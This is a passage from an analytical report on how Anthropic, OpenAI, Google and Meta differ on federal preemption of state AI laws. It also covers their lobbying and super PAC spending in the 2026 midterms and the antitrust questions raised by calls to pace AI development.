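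The companies differ more clearly on preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that a second attempt at preemption, in a defence bill, also failed. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to override state laws that the administration considers too burdensome (AP, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026). The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have frozen state laws on how companies develop models for three years, in exchange for federal audits.

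OpenAI thinks only the federal government should regulate AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Any company that does business in 50 states would prefer one set of rules, so this position doesn't necessarily show bad faith. But *Markup* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, found that OpenAI's own federal proposal that month specified preemption of state laws far more fully than how to measure models, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing. If Congress passed the preemption part first, the states would lose their powers before anyone had built the federal system meant to replace state regulation.

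Amodei takes the opposite position. He wants any federal law to serve mainly as a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to limit its legal exposure would have asked for a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. Amodei's position is better evidence of sincerity than Anthropic's support for SB 53, because a stricter state law or a large jury award could cost Anthropic a lot of money.

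### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies must report their lobbying spending to Congress. The first-half figures below come from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), and the third-quarter figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The donations include money from the companies' leaders.

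| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 | $3.53 million | $2.22 million |
| Federal lobbying, July to September 2026 | $2.11 million | $1.53 million |
| Large political donations | About $40 million from the company to Public First Action; $1 million from Amodei to its super PAC network | $25 million from Greg Brockman and his wife to Leading the Future |
| What the recipients support | Stricter oversight of AI | A single, lighter federal law |

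Both companies spent a record amount on lobbying in the third quarter, but still less than Google, which regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

The filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but not which side it took. Anthropic listed chip export controls, children's online safety and a bill to make data centre developers pay their own electricity costs. OpenAI listed safety oversight, cybersecurity tests for frontier models, copyright, and antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that AI companies' lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support. The filings don't show whether she is right. If the companies published the letters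 and draft amendments they send to Congress, people could compare them with the essays.

Campaign money is easier to interpret because it is spent for or against named candidates. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal elections if it stays formally independent of the candidates. One super PAC, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with backing from Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. An affiliated group also announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal law that would override state ones.

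The sharpest conflict between OpenAI's public statements and its leaders' spending involves Bores, who sponsored a safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores lost in June. OpenAI says it is independent of Leading the Future, and Brockman's donations to the group are not the company's. But Brockman is OpenAI's president, and its global policy chief was reportedly involved in conceiving the group, according to the Los Angeles Times. Five months after his money helped defeat Bores, Brockman co-wrote an essay asking for shared safety standards.

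Brockman backed out of giving the network another $25 million in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which cites The New York Times. Altman endorsed pacing that same month, so Brockman may have been bringing his donations into line with that position. He may also have backed out because it was a bad time to be seen funding election campaigns for the AI industry. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and the experts he interviewed blamed the public's hostility to AI.

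Leading the Future doesn't oppose every rule. It supported Representative Jay Obernolte (Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*). His June draft combined the freeze on state laws with audits and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The group's donors may be willing to accept federal oversight in exchange for an end to state regulation.

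Anthropic's money matches its public position much better. According to records reviewed for Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge says Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections. The condition restricts less than it seems to, because a group that gets $40 million for other work can spend more of its remaining donations on campaigns. Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53.

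These amounts are small for Anthropic, whose $40 million is about 0.4% of what it spent on research and development in half a year. Whom Anthropic funded is better evidence than how much it gave, because it was paying to strengthen politicians who might restrict it. But it was also buying influence over what the restrictions would be. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) objects to both sides' money for that reason, and counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI developers, executives and investors. A member of Congress who owes a seat partly to Anthropic's donations may find it easier to back Amodei's outline than a law Anthropic dislikes.

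Google and Meta look less committed to regulation. Hassabis has called for a standards body, but Google's lobbying is far larger than any public campaign it has run for one. A corporate committee at its parent company, Alphabet, donates to candidates of both parties. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Meta planned to put $65 million into state contests, $20 million of it through a California super PAC. Lau and colleagues describe the aim as electing candidates friendly to AI and its developers. Meta AI's chief scientist signed the July statement on pacing, but the company's political money went to the states, which have produced most of the binding rules.

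### Is antitrust law an obstacle or an excuse?

US law bars competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. On September 18, six days after Amodei and Altman called for pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

OpenAI representatives have told reporters that the company discussed pausing development with Anthropic and Google. These plaintiffs need that kind of evidence, because similar public statements aren't normally enough to prove an agreement. A safety motive may not be much of a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could forbid competitive bidding because cheap engineering was unsafe. A private pact to delay models or cap their abilities would therefore carry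 a real legal risk, so Amodei had grounds for asking the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks.

Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from giving its own safety researchers more chips, admitting evaluators or publishing its methods. Altman conceded this in a September post, which appears in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection in the same quarter, which is consistent as long as the protection is for joint work and the company takes the steps that don't require it.

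A full exemption may also be more than the companies need. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about it in November, most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department can already tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a joint plan, though that wouldn't stop private lawsuits like the one in September. A speed limit set by Congress would avoid most of the problem, because companies that obey the same law don't have to make agreements with each other.
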